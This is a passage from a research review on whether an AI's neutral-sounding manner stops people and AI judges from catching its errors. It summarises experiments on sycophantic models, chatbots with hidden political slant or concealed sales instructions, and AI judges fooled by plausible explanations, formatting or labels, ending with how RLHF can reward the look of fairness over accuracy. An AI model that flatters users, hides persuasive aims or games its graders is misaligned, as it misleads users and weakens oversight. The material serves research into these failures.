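Suppose an AI makes 100 claims, 10 of them false, and a reader accepts 80% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. The reader ends up with 72 true beliefs and 6 false ones. Suppose a warning then makes the reader accept 28% fewer claims of both kinds, leaving about 52 true beliefs and 4 false ones. The reader has avoided roughly 2 false beliefs and lost about 20 true ones, and the share of accepted claims that are false is still about 8%. A warning helps readers check claims only if it reduces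 acceptance of false claims by a larger percentage than it reduces acceptance of true ones.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring this, because its two experiments used a misleading AI-written article. The article influenced the reasoning of the 1,223 participants regardless of whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. A warning beforehand reduced their general trust in information from AI but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. Neither a standard disclaimer that AI content may be misleading nor an attempt to increase trust had any impact.

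Correcting the article's content afterwards did reduce its influence, and combining the correction with the warning eliminated it. This is probably because a warning about the source doesn't identify the mistake. Readers who distrust AI in general still have to work out which part of a plausible article is wrong, and if they can't, they may have nothing to replace it with.

This result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, that people would catch the errors they miss if they trusted the source less. Lower trust may be necessary for some readers to start checking, but it wasn't enough here. The result also suggests that the extra arguing in the other experiments might not have helped people much in catching a subtle error.

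No experiment here varied both an AI's apparent neutrality and the quality of its evidence in the same study. Costello and colleagues disclosed the AI's aim in one version and removed its facts in another. If they had combined these changes, they could have tested whether people are worse at telling good evidence from bad when the AI seems neutral. A version that mixed a few false figures with true ones would be even closer to what a reviewer faces.

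## Do people notice when a neutral-sounding AI is slanted or wrong?

If people could tell a model that is neutral from one that only sounds neutral, an impartial manner would do little harm. Researchers have tested indirectly whether people can, by giving them an AI that flatters them, favours a party, promotes certain products or gets things wrong, then asking what they noticed or measuring what they did.

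### Flattery that passes for objectivity

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, collected 2,000 Reddit posts in which the poster described a dispute and the forum judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the 11 models they tested sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

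The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat each participant's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Participants who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and rated its answers 9% higher in quality.

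Participants in both experiments wrote a short reflection on the AI. About 7% of reflections on the flattering version called it objective, unbiased or neutral, compared with 8% for the other version, a difference that could be due to chance. One person said the flattering version gave "helpful guidance free from bias". If people were good at recognising flattery, they should have called the flattering version objective much less often than the other one.

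People volunteered these comments, so they don't show what the other 92% or so thought. The comparison version in the live conversations was told to take the opposite side, so it wasn't neutral either. A third version that weighed both people's conduct in the dispute would have shown whether people see real balance as more objective than flattery.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes a similar result among novices who worked on machine-learning problems with a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot. They noticed that the less sycophantic one offered more alternative ideas, but they didn't rate the two significantly differently for helpfulness or reliability. One participant was sure that a model couldn't be overfitting (learning quirks of its training data) because it used only six features. When the less sycophantic chatbot corrected this, the participant ignored the correction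 and later rated the chatbot low on reliability because of it.

### Recognising a slant without resisting it

Political slant might be easier to notice, since most people know roughly what each party's case sounds like. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans discussed policy with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the model answer some of them as a radical Republican and others as a radical Democrat, without naming a party or speaking in the first person. The researchers chose the wording of these instructions partly because it hid the slant well. A third group talked to a version instructed to answer as a neutral citizen.

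In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, discussed it with the model and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the Republican version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the Democratic version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

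The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things, such as citizens' safety or a more equitable society. Emphasis alone can create a slant like this, leaving no false statement for a careful reader to object to.

Afterwards, 54% of the participants who had talked to a slanted version said it was probably or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between the model's influence on these people and on the rest, so noticing the bias did not detectably protect them.

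Noticing the bias may still have helped people somewhat. Only about 100 people recognised it, and they were split across two parties and two kinds of slant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also couldn't control who noticed. If the people the model pushed hardest were also the most likely to notice, that would have hidden any benefit of noticing.

The 54% is hard to interpret because the analysis left out how many people thought the neutral version was biased. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* shows why this matters.

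In this 2026 study, judges watched two sides argue for opposing answers. The judges reported bias in 49% to 61% of the debates where the researchers had introduced it, but also in 49% of the debates without introduced bias. Judges who merely sensed bias followed the biased side no less than others did. Those who could identify which side was biased followed it less.

In the political experiment, even the version instructed to be neutral changed people's opinions. On topics that liberals usually support, both Democrats and Republicans shifted in a liberal direction after talking to it. As an explanation, Fisher and colleagues suggest that people may not follow party lines on obscure issues when they have no cues from their party.

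### Hiding a sales pitch

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether a model can gain influence by hiding its aim. They asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the named books that were actually promoted, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

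| How participants shopped | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, promoted books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, promoted books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hiding the chatbot's intent to persuade roughly halved both its influence and the detection score. By chance, 20% of participants would have chosen a promoted book. Open persuasion raised that share by about 41 percentage points, and hidden persuasion raised it by about 21. This counts against the idea that an AI becomes more persuasive simply by seeming more neutral.

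The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its aim, partly because it had to treat the books more evenly to look impartial. When it persuaded openly, it wrote 67 more words about a promoted book than about another book, and often added caveats to the others. When it hid its aim, the difference in length fell to 29 words and the caveats became less lopsided. Differences in wording like these accounted statistically for more than 90% of the gap in persuasion.

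Only 22% of participants reported bias when the chatbot persuaded openly, and 15% when it hid its aim. But on average, 80% of the books these participants named in the first case, and 68% in the second, really were promoted. A "Sponsored" label with a warning raised the detection score to 35.1% without significantly reducing persuasion.

A promoted book wasn't a wrong answer, however. Salvi and colleagues chose the promoted books at random, so some would have suited the reader. The experiment measures how often people noticed steering, not how often they would notice a false claim about a book.

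### The same arguments in a plainer tone

Concealment changed what the chatbot wrote as well as how it sounded. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) came closer to isolating tone by giving an AI assistant the same arguments in every version. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city planning flood barriers, where experts had recommended setting money aside for risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again.

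The assistant was either neutral in tone or warm, praising the participant's questions and using a few emojis. It also either did or didn't tailor its explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The table shows how many points participants' confidence in the experts fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Tone | Untailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| Warm | 4.0 | 8.2 |

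The neutral, untailored assistant persuaded people most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring made it significantly less persuasive, but adding both did not. Tone made no detectable difference when averaged over tailored and untailored answers, so the result doesn't show that a neutral tone is more persuasive in general.

The differences didn't carry over to decisions. Of the participants who had first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after the conversation, and the share ranged only from 54% to 60% across the four versions.

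Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade. That would fit the worry about impartial models, since readers of a plain answer get no such warning. But the emojis may instead have made the assistant seem less competent, and the tailored answers contained about 21 extra words unrelated to the budget.

One trust scale combined ratings of whether the assistant was unbiased, was honest and had integrity. The neutral, untailored version averaged 5.09 out of 7 and the others between 4.79 and 4.87, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, participants leaned towards agreeing with these descriptions, although the assistant had instructions to argue only against the experts.

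Knowing about AI didn't clearly help. Participants who reported more familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" trusted the assistant slightly less on this scale but were more likely to reject the experts' budget. But in the political experiment, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less influenced on one type of topic. Both studies relied on people's own estimates of their knowledge, which may partly measure confidence.

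The flood budget had no right answer, so nobody can tell whether the people who changed their minds made a mistake. In the second flattery experiment, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute, and the forum's verdict gave a rough standard for who was right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues rewrote each response in the tone of a close friend while keeping its content. The friendlier tone didn't affect how far participants thought they were in the right, but changing which side the AI took moved their ratings by two points on a seven-point scale.

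### When clinicians read an AI's analysis

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience and collected 939 of their decisions on US medical licensing exam questions, which have right answers. Participants answered a question alone, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answer.

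The analyses raised accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. On average across the models, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of decisions. This never happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 93.4% of its questions correctly, but did in 6.6% of decisions with a small model that was right only half the time.

When participants had started with the right answer and the model was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 10.3% of the time. When they had started with a wrong answer and the model was right, they switched to the right one only 36.4% of the time. The models' answers were right in 65.0% of decisions, so participants who could see which answer an analysis favoured would have scored higher by always following it. Too little trust seems to have lowered their scores more than too much trust did.

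Some harmful changes to participants' answers followed very mild wording from the AI. One question concerned a patient with earwax who reported hearing well. A participant gave up a right answer because the AI wrote that the wax "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss". The most common reason participants gave for changing their answers, found in 58.9% of the cases the researchers coded, was that they saw the AI as a reliable or expert source. This deference to expertise needn't depend on the AI seeming neutral.

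The researchers attribute part of the harm to the way models present information, and they define this loss as

loss = R*(ℓ) − R(ℓ),

where R(ℓ) is the average payoff people get after reading an analysis in wording ℓ, and R*(ℓ) is what an ideal reasoner would get from the same analysis. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, R(ℓ) was 0.575 in this study. R*(ℓ) is unknown, but would be at least 0.65 if the ideal reasoner could identify and follow the model's answer.

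That would make the loss at least 0.075, but the wording may not be the cause. Stubbornness or a general distrust of AI would produce the same gap. The researchers would have to give people the same information in different wordings to separate these causes. They held the information fixed only in a test with decision-makers simulated by another language model, so the human results can't show whether a more neutral analysis would have misled people more or less often.

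### Planted errors and the missing experiment

No experiment has turned up that varies how impartial a model seems and counts how many planted errors people find. The closest match, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), varied how certain the model sounded. The researchers showed each of 800 participants a picture, a short description of a moral situation, and an AI's verdict with its reasoning. They left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, introducing a contradiction or adding an invented detail. They also made the wording hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely", "suggests") or confident ("definitely", "clear"). Participants then answered whether the reasoning contained an error.

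People reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These averages include cases where the reasoning had no errors, so part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms. Still, if an impartial manner mainly means measured language, this result counts against the hypothesis, because people reported errors more often when the wording was measured than when it was confident.

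Tone had no detectable effect on how much participants trusted the AI or agreed with its verdict. People can therefore become less critical without reporting more trust, and a study that measures only reported trust could miss the change.

Participants' opinion of the verdict had a larger effect on how often they reported errors. The next table separates verdicts that matched the accepted label for the situation from verdicts that didn't. Participants mostly agreed with the verdicts that matched.

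| Reasoning | Reported an error, matching verdict | Reported an error, other verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

The missing step is the closest of these to a subtle error, and participants overlooked it more often than not. They reported more errors of every kind when they tended to dislike the verdict, but they also found fault with 27% of the sound reasoning. For missing steps, the rates give a d′ (a measure of how well people tell flawed reasoning from sound) of about 1.3 for matching verdicts and 0.6 for disliked ones. Disagreement made people demand more before accepting the reasoning, but it didn't make them better at judging whether it was sound. These estimates are rough because each percentage is based on an average of only 100 people.

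An impartial manner might have the opposite effect. If it makes people less inclined to dispute a conclusion, they may report fewer errors, real and imagined, even though they can tell good reasoning from bad just as well. Park and colleagues didn't test this, because their neutral wording expressed moderate certainty and included no claim to be unbiased or to cover both sides.

A direct test would present the same answers with and without an impartial manner, plant a subtle error in some, and ask readers how neutral the source seems. It would also let readers look things up, since many subtle errors can't be found any other way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 35% in the share of errors caught, researchers would need about 1,500 readers of flawed answers for each manner, if each person read one answer.

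## Do AI judges accept more errors when an answer sounds neutral and reasonable?

AI judges may mistake a reasonable-sounding answer for a right one, even though they don't get tired or bored as people do. They learn from human writing, and often from human ratings, and may have picked up this tendency there. They are also easier to test than people, because a researcher can show a judge the same wrong answer many times and change only the words around it.

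### Explaining a wrong answer

Cai and colleagues tested 14 AI judges with JUPE ("judge under plausible explanation"). Each item has a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and the judge must decide from the picture whether the answer is right. The pictures include medical images, charts, and scenes with questions that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. In the main set, GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions, 84 correctly and 96 wrongly. The judges saw no reference answer and chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

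The researchers kept the picture, question and answer fixed and changed only the text that came with the answer. In most versions, GPT-5.4 mini wrote 80 to 100 words supporting the answer. Some of these texts were plain explanations, for example that Ethiopia is second lowest on a chart of GDP per capita because its line ends just above Pakistan's, which is the lowest. Others were the step-by-step reasoning that the model wrote when it first answered. A third kind used one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as compliments, expert endorsement or threats. For comparison, some judges were given generic text that would suit any picture, or reasoning about a different question.

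| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Plain explanations lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points on average, and persuasive arguments lowered it by 12.5. When judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, they accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time once it came with a plausible one, compared with 10% when it came with generic text.

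The judges answered only 52% of these questions correctly on their own, so Cai and colleagues added 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer 93% of the easy questions, but persuasive arguments still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%, so a judge can evidently accept a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly.

### More lenient, but no worse at telling right from wrong

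The explanations also made judges reject fewer right answers. In signal detection terms, the judges' acceptance threshold fell by about 0.4 standard deviations, while d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, showed no clear change. For plain explanations, the estimated change in d′ was +0.04, with a margin of error from −0.16 to +0.26. A small drop is therefore possible, but d′ was already low without any explanation, at about 0.5 based on the average rates.

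The change barely shows in overall accuracy. The share of correct verdicts fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also accepted more right answers, which offset most of the extra errors they accepted. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate even though it caught fewer errors.

Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and plain explanations change its rejection rates by the average amounts. It will accept about 13 more wrong answers and 96 more right ones. Whether that is an improvement overall depends on how much harm a missed error does.

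These judges mostly seem to have lowered their threshold for accepting an answer, whereas the hypothesis predicts that they would become worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They still used the pictures. When the researchers replaced the pictures with blank images for 11 of the judges, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones fell in 40 of 44 comparisons.

### Calm explanations work as well as pushy ones

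Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each explanation contained, from 1 (neutral description) to 5 (mostly persuasion). Two of them were also judges in the study, and one of these, GPT-5.4 mini, had written the explanations, but all three agreed closely about which techniques were the most rhetorical. Plain explanations averaged 1.5, and the persuasive techniques averaged from about 1.8 to 3.0. The more rhetorical techniques didn't lower the correct-rejection rate any further than the less rhetorical ones (the correlation was 0.00). When the model writing the explanations could see the picture, threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered the rate by 15.2 points, and arguments packed with information, the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4.

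A wrong answer therefore doesn't need pushy language to get past an AI judge. Neutral and persuasive tones did about equally well, so the result doesn't show that a neutral tone is more dangerous. None of the techniques averaged above 3 on the scale, so the test is weak evidence about very heavy-handed writing.

The generic text is better evidence of how an impartial manner affects judges. It opens "After carefully examining the image and considering all relevant factors" and ends by offering a conclusion with "moderate confidence". It sounds thorough and measured, but contains nothing about the picture. It made judges slightly stricter, when it should have made them more lenient if they accepted answers because the writer sounded careful.

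The judges became much stricter when an answer came with reasoning about a different question. All 14 raised their threshold for accepting an answer, and on average they rejected more than half of the right answers. The subject of the explanation clearly affected their judgments. Specific support for the answer seems to have made these judges more willing to accept it, and manner alone did not.

However, a real impartial answer has both the manner and the specific support, and the manner might have more effect when combined with that support. Researchers could test this by giving judges the same plain explanation with and without a sentence claiming that the writer had weighed the evidence without bias. No published test of AI judges appears to vary claims of objectivity like this. One of the persuasive arguments in JUPE appeals to comparing the values on a chart "directly and fairly", but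 Cai and colleagues didn't measure the effect of such appeals separately.

### Which judges resisted, and what didn't help

The averages combine results that differ widely between judges. Plain explanations cut the correct-rejection rate of the eight open models, which are mostly small, by about 20 points. InternVL3.5-8B went from rejecting 42% of wrong answers to 10%. Four of the six commercial models lost between 4 and 13 points across the three kinds of supportive text.

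The other two became better at rejecting wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, initially the strongest judge, rose from 61.5% to 67.7% with plain explanations, but generic text had much the same effect, so the content of the explanations seems to have mattered little. GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 28.1% to 38.5% because it got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But in a further test with different pictures, plain explanations lowered Gemini's rate by 1.7 points and Luna's by 4.2.

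A developer that uses its best model as a judge probably has less to worry about than the average suggests. The researchers also set the commercial judges to their lowest level of reasoning, which may have made them easier to mislead. But asking six of the open judges to reason before giving a verdict didn't solve the problem. With reasoning, their average rating of wrong answers without explanations rose from 56 to 62 on a scale from 0 to 100, and explanations raised it by another 10 to 12 points.

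The effect also grew when the answer looked more like ordinary model output. In most of the tests, the judge saw the answer and the explanation in separate fields. When the researchers merged them into one response, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points, compared with about 14 when the fields were separate.

Cai and colleagues then added a single sentence to the instructions of ten judges that were reading persuasive arguments. With no explanation to read, these judges had rejected 40.2% of the wrong answers.

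| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting answers | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Telling judges to be conservative recovered 6 of the 16 points lost. Two small Gemma models account for about three-quarters of that gain, but the share of right answers they rejected also rose by about 15 points. The other eight judges gained only 2 points on average. Warning judges about the explanation had almost no effect, much as a general warning about AI content did little to protect people from a misleading article.

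### A grader that passed neutral-sounding replies

JUPE concerns questions with right answers. But AI judges can more easily mistake a neutral tone for a good answer when they grade even-handedness. In the Paired Prompts test, a model gets matching requests from opposite political sides, and a judge compares its responses. Anthropic usually uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and it had GPT-5 also grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check.

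The two judges, Claude and GPT-5, agreed on 92% of verdicts, but their scores differed most for Llama 4. When Anthropic reviewed those cases by hand, it found neutral-sounding but unhelpful responses in pairs that GPT-5 had passed and Claude had failed. For example, one user might ask for the case for stricter gun laws and get four developed arguments, while another asks for the case against them and reads only that the issue is complex and that people hold different views. Nothing in the second response is biased or false, but it doesn't give the user the arguments they asked for.

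This is the most direct evidence that an AI judge can mistake a neutral manner for the quality it is supposed to measure, but it is thin. Anthropic doesn't report how many such cases there were, and GPT-5 may just have been the more lenient judge. It also passed pairs in which both users got useful answers but one answer was clearly more persuasive, and manner wasn't the problem in those pairs. Anthropic also couldn't give the two judges the same threshold, because Claude's verdict comes from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, while GPT-5 writes its verdict out.

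Much of the 92% agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs pass. The six models in the original test scored about 90% on average, and two judges that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them. Agreement on the failures would be better evidence of whether a judge can detect problems in a neutral-sounding reply.

### Emotional and agreeable wording

Researchers can also test whether AI judges reward a neutral tone by making an answer less neutral. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven language models and eight "typed decision models" as judges. Typed decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. The judges chose between two answers to the same question. In the test of tone, both answers reached the right result, but one was clearer. The researchers used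 versions in which GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten either answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

A typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the clearer answer had an emotional tone. Tone was the strongest bias in these models, and it also affected the five language models from 2026, at least as much as it had affected two judges from 2024. An answer with an even tone therefore avoids a penalty.

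Some of that penalty may be deserved. In the researchers' example of a frustrated tone, a comparison of two decimals "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality". Rewriting a maths answer like that makes it less clear as well as less neutral, and its clarity had made it the better answer. Few assistants write this way, so most answers already avoid the penalty and would gain nothing from being more impartial. The contrast with JUPE, where rhetoric made no difference, may also come from how extreme these rewrites are, or from asking judges to compare two answers instead of scoring one.

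In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language models acting as judges favoured sycophantic responses about 75–85% of the time, while people favoured them about half the time. So although AI judges favour an even tone, they could mark down an impartial answer for neither flattering users nor endorsing their views, which is part of what developers mean by impartiality.

### Cautious wording can cost marks

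Hedging is also part of a measured manner, but it seems to make AI judges harsher rather than more lenient. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges that are now old, including GPT-4o, by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to answers without changing the content. Most of the judges were harsher on answers with either kind of phrase than on answers with neither, and harshest on the uncertain ones. Human judges based their verdicts on whether the answer was right.

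In one of the tasks, the judges had a reference answer to compare with, so the wording should have made no difference. But when Llama-3-8B assessed answers by GPT-4, it accepted 95% of the right ones in their original wording and only 48% after the researchers added hedges. It also rejected more of the wrong ones, 87% instead of 47%. Its threshold for accepting an answer therefore rose by about 1.5 standard deviations, and d′, which measures how well it distinguished right answers from wrong ones, fell from roughly 1.6 to 1.1. The results for the much larger Llama-3-70B changed little. It accepted 92% of the right answers with hedges and 95% without, and its d′ stayed at about 2.1.

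Hedging therefore made the smaller judge less likely to accept a wrong answer. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people also reported errors more often in hedged reasoning than in confident reasoning. If impartial training makes models hedge more, it could help reviewers catch errors, but it would also lower honest models' scores. In a further test, hedges in a stronger model's answers made judges switch their preference to a weaker model's answers more than 30% of the time.

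A newer test of 18 judges suggests that good ones are much less sensitive to confident wording, though not indifferent to it. For Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, a model rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse one had a misleading quality, such as an assertive tone, and the better one had less of it. The researchers then calculated the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong:

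flip rate = (verdicts right before the rewrite and wrong after it) / (verdicts right before the rewrite).

| Judge | Assertive wording | Emotional tone | References to authority | Attractive formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 5.5% | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 8.3% | 5.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% | 10.6% | 12.9% | 22.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.3% | 22.3% | 28.2% | 41.1% |
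| Prometheus-7B | 68.4% | 51.4% | 62.5% | 53.2% |

Prometheus-7B, a small model trained to grade answers, was the worst of the 18 models on assertive wording. General-purpose models usually did better than specialised ones.

Because the rewriting changed both answers, we can't tell from these figures whether judges reward confidence or punish its absence. The flip rate also includes verdicts that changed by chance. Across all 12 types of bias tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291, so much of its flip rate may be noise. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the numbers were 1,087 and 118, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Lukassen and colleagues handled this better by sending each original prompt twice and subtracting the verdicts that changed without any rewrite.

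### Formatting, citations and names

Balanced answers often come with headings and bullet points, one list for each side. Judges may like that layout whatever it contains. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type. A fair judge should call these pairs ties. Soumik scored the bias as

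b = P(judge prefers markdown) − P(judge prefers plain prose),

which is 0 for a judge with no preference and 1 for one that always picks markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3-70B 0.40. GPT-4o scored only 0.10.

Markdown may be easier to read, which would make a preference for it reasonable. To check, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it 73–97% of the time on the same pairs. Two people are too few to settle what readers prefer, but the gap is large. A pros-and-cons list might therefore gain marks for its layout as well as its balance.

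Citations can also make an answer look objective, and they seem to have swayed older judges. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, adding references to the worse answer flipped 28% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct verdicts. Newer judges often favor an answer less when it has citations. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to one of two answers. The typical decision model picked the better answer 66% of the time without citations, 81% when the worse answer had one and 41% when the better answer did. The 2026 language models also favored the better answer less when it had an invented citation. Marking an answer down for an invented source is sensible, but nobody has shown that these judges would treat a genuine one differently.

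Being told who wrote something also affects AI judges' decisions. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models scored the same work 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's. The actual author made no significant difference to the scores. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 models compared literary passages and chose an AI-written passage 25.8 percentage points more often when it was falsely labeled as human-written than when it was labeled correctly.

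When the models in the literary experiment explained their choices, they described the same features of a passage favourably under one label and unfavourably under the other. A judge's explanation may therefore not reveal that a label, or a neutral manner, influenced its verdict.

These experiments varied authorship rather than apparent neutrality, and questions of literary taste have no right answer. Some labels also no longer have much effect. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026, and none showed a clear bias towards an answer credited to a famous model or towards one that most people supposedly preferred. Of the eight decision models, three showed a clear bias towards the first kind of answer and five towards the second.

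### Judges do catch some factual errors

A pleasant manner doesn't hide every mistake from AI judges. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, found that judges often don't give good marks to well-written answers containing false claims. The researchers took good answers to 50 questions and had GPT-4o introduce various faults while keeping the surface quality high. Six judges then scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 10.

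The AI judges lowered their scores far more for false content than for style. Factual errors brought GPT-4o's average down from 9.12 to 4.00, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 8.96 to 3.22 and GPT-5.1's from 9.20 to 3.38. A wrong or irrelevant reference to an authority lowered GPT-4o's score about as much, to 3.94. Unnecessary length had little effect, with an average score of 8.78.

The result is hard to interpret because the faulty answers' scores don't match how they were selected. To make sure these answers looked good, the researchers kept only those that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored at 9 or above. Yet GPT-4o later gave the answers with factual errors an average score of 4.00. Either the selection didn't work as described, in which case the errors may have been obvious, or GPT-4o's scores for the same answers were very unstable, in which case a good score in a single test wouldn't mean much.

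People worry more about subtle errors from impartial models than obvious ones, and *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a hint about the subtle ones. In the study, 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses, first overall and then on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and detail. Among 19 of these judges, when two disagreed about which response was better overall, they still agreed 86% of the time about which one had more of a given quality. Agreement was 92% for harmfulness but only 64% for factual accuracy, not far above the 50% that random choices would produce.

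Judges that choose different winners usually recognize the same differences in style but disagree about how much they matter. They are much less likely to agree on which response is more accurate. Judges also differ in their priorities. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. When a judge can't tell which of two answers contains the error, its preferences about other qualities have more influence on its verdict.

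The experiments on decision models support this. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, an irrelevant cue reversed 30% of the verdicts in which the model had been less than 60% sure, but only 3% of those in which it had been more than 90% sure. Emotional tone and invented citations, however, overturned confident verdicts as well. A subtle error is likely to leave a judge unsure, and so more easily influenced by how the answer is written. A second judge may not help much in such cases, because the decision models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts.

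## Can training on reviewers' approval reward the look of fairness over accuracy?

People and AI judges approve some wrong answers that read well. If a developer trains a model on their judgments, the model may learn to write more such answers.

### From a rater's taste to a model's habit

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a language model on raters' choices between pairs of answers. They first use the choices to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts from an answer's text how much raters would like it. They then adjust the language model to write more answers that the reward model scores highly.

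Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the share of raters who prefer one answer into a difference in reward. If raters choose a fair-sounding answer over an equally accurate blunt one 60% of the time, the fair-sounding answer gets a reward about 0.41 higher, the natural logarithm of 60/40. Raters can cause this difference without intending to, through a slight preference repeated over thousands of comparisons.

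Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what training then does with the reward. In their idealised version, each answer y starts with some probability, and training changes it according to its reward r:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β × r(y)),

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high reward. Suppose the fair-sounding and blunt answers start out equally likely. At β = 1, the model gives the fair-sounding one 60% of the time, just as often as raters prefer it. At β = 5, it does so 88% of the time. Training can therefore turn a mild taste into a strong habit, although it can only select among answers that the model already gives now and then.

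Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of responses to choose from, the chosen response endorsed the mistake more often on the questions where endorsement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

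### When a wrong answer earns more than a right one

The same reasoning applies to an impartial manner. Let the reward be

r = a + w × m,

where a is the share of an answer's claims that are true, m is how impartial the answer sounds on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is the weight that manner carries.

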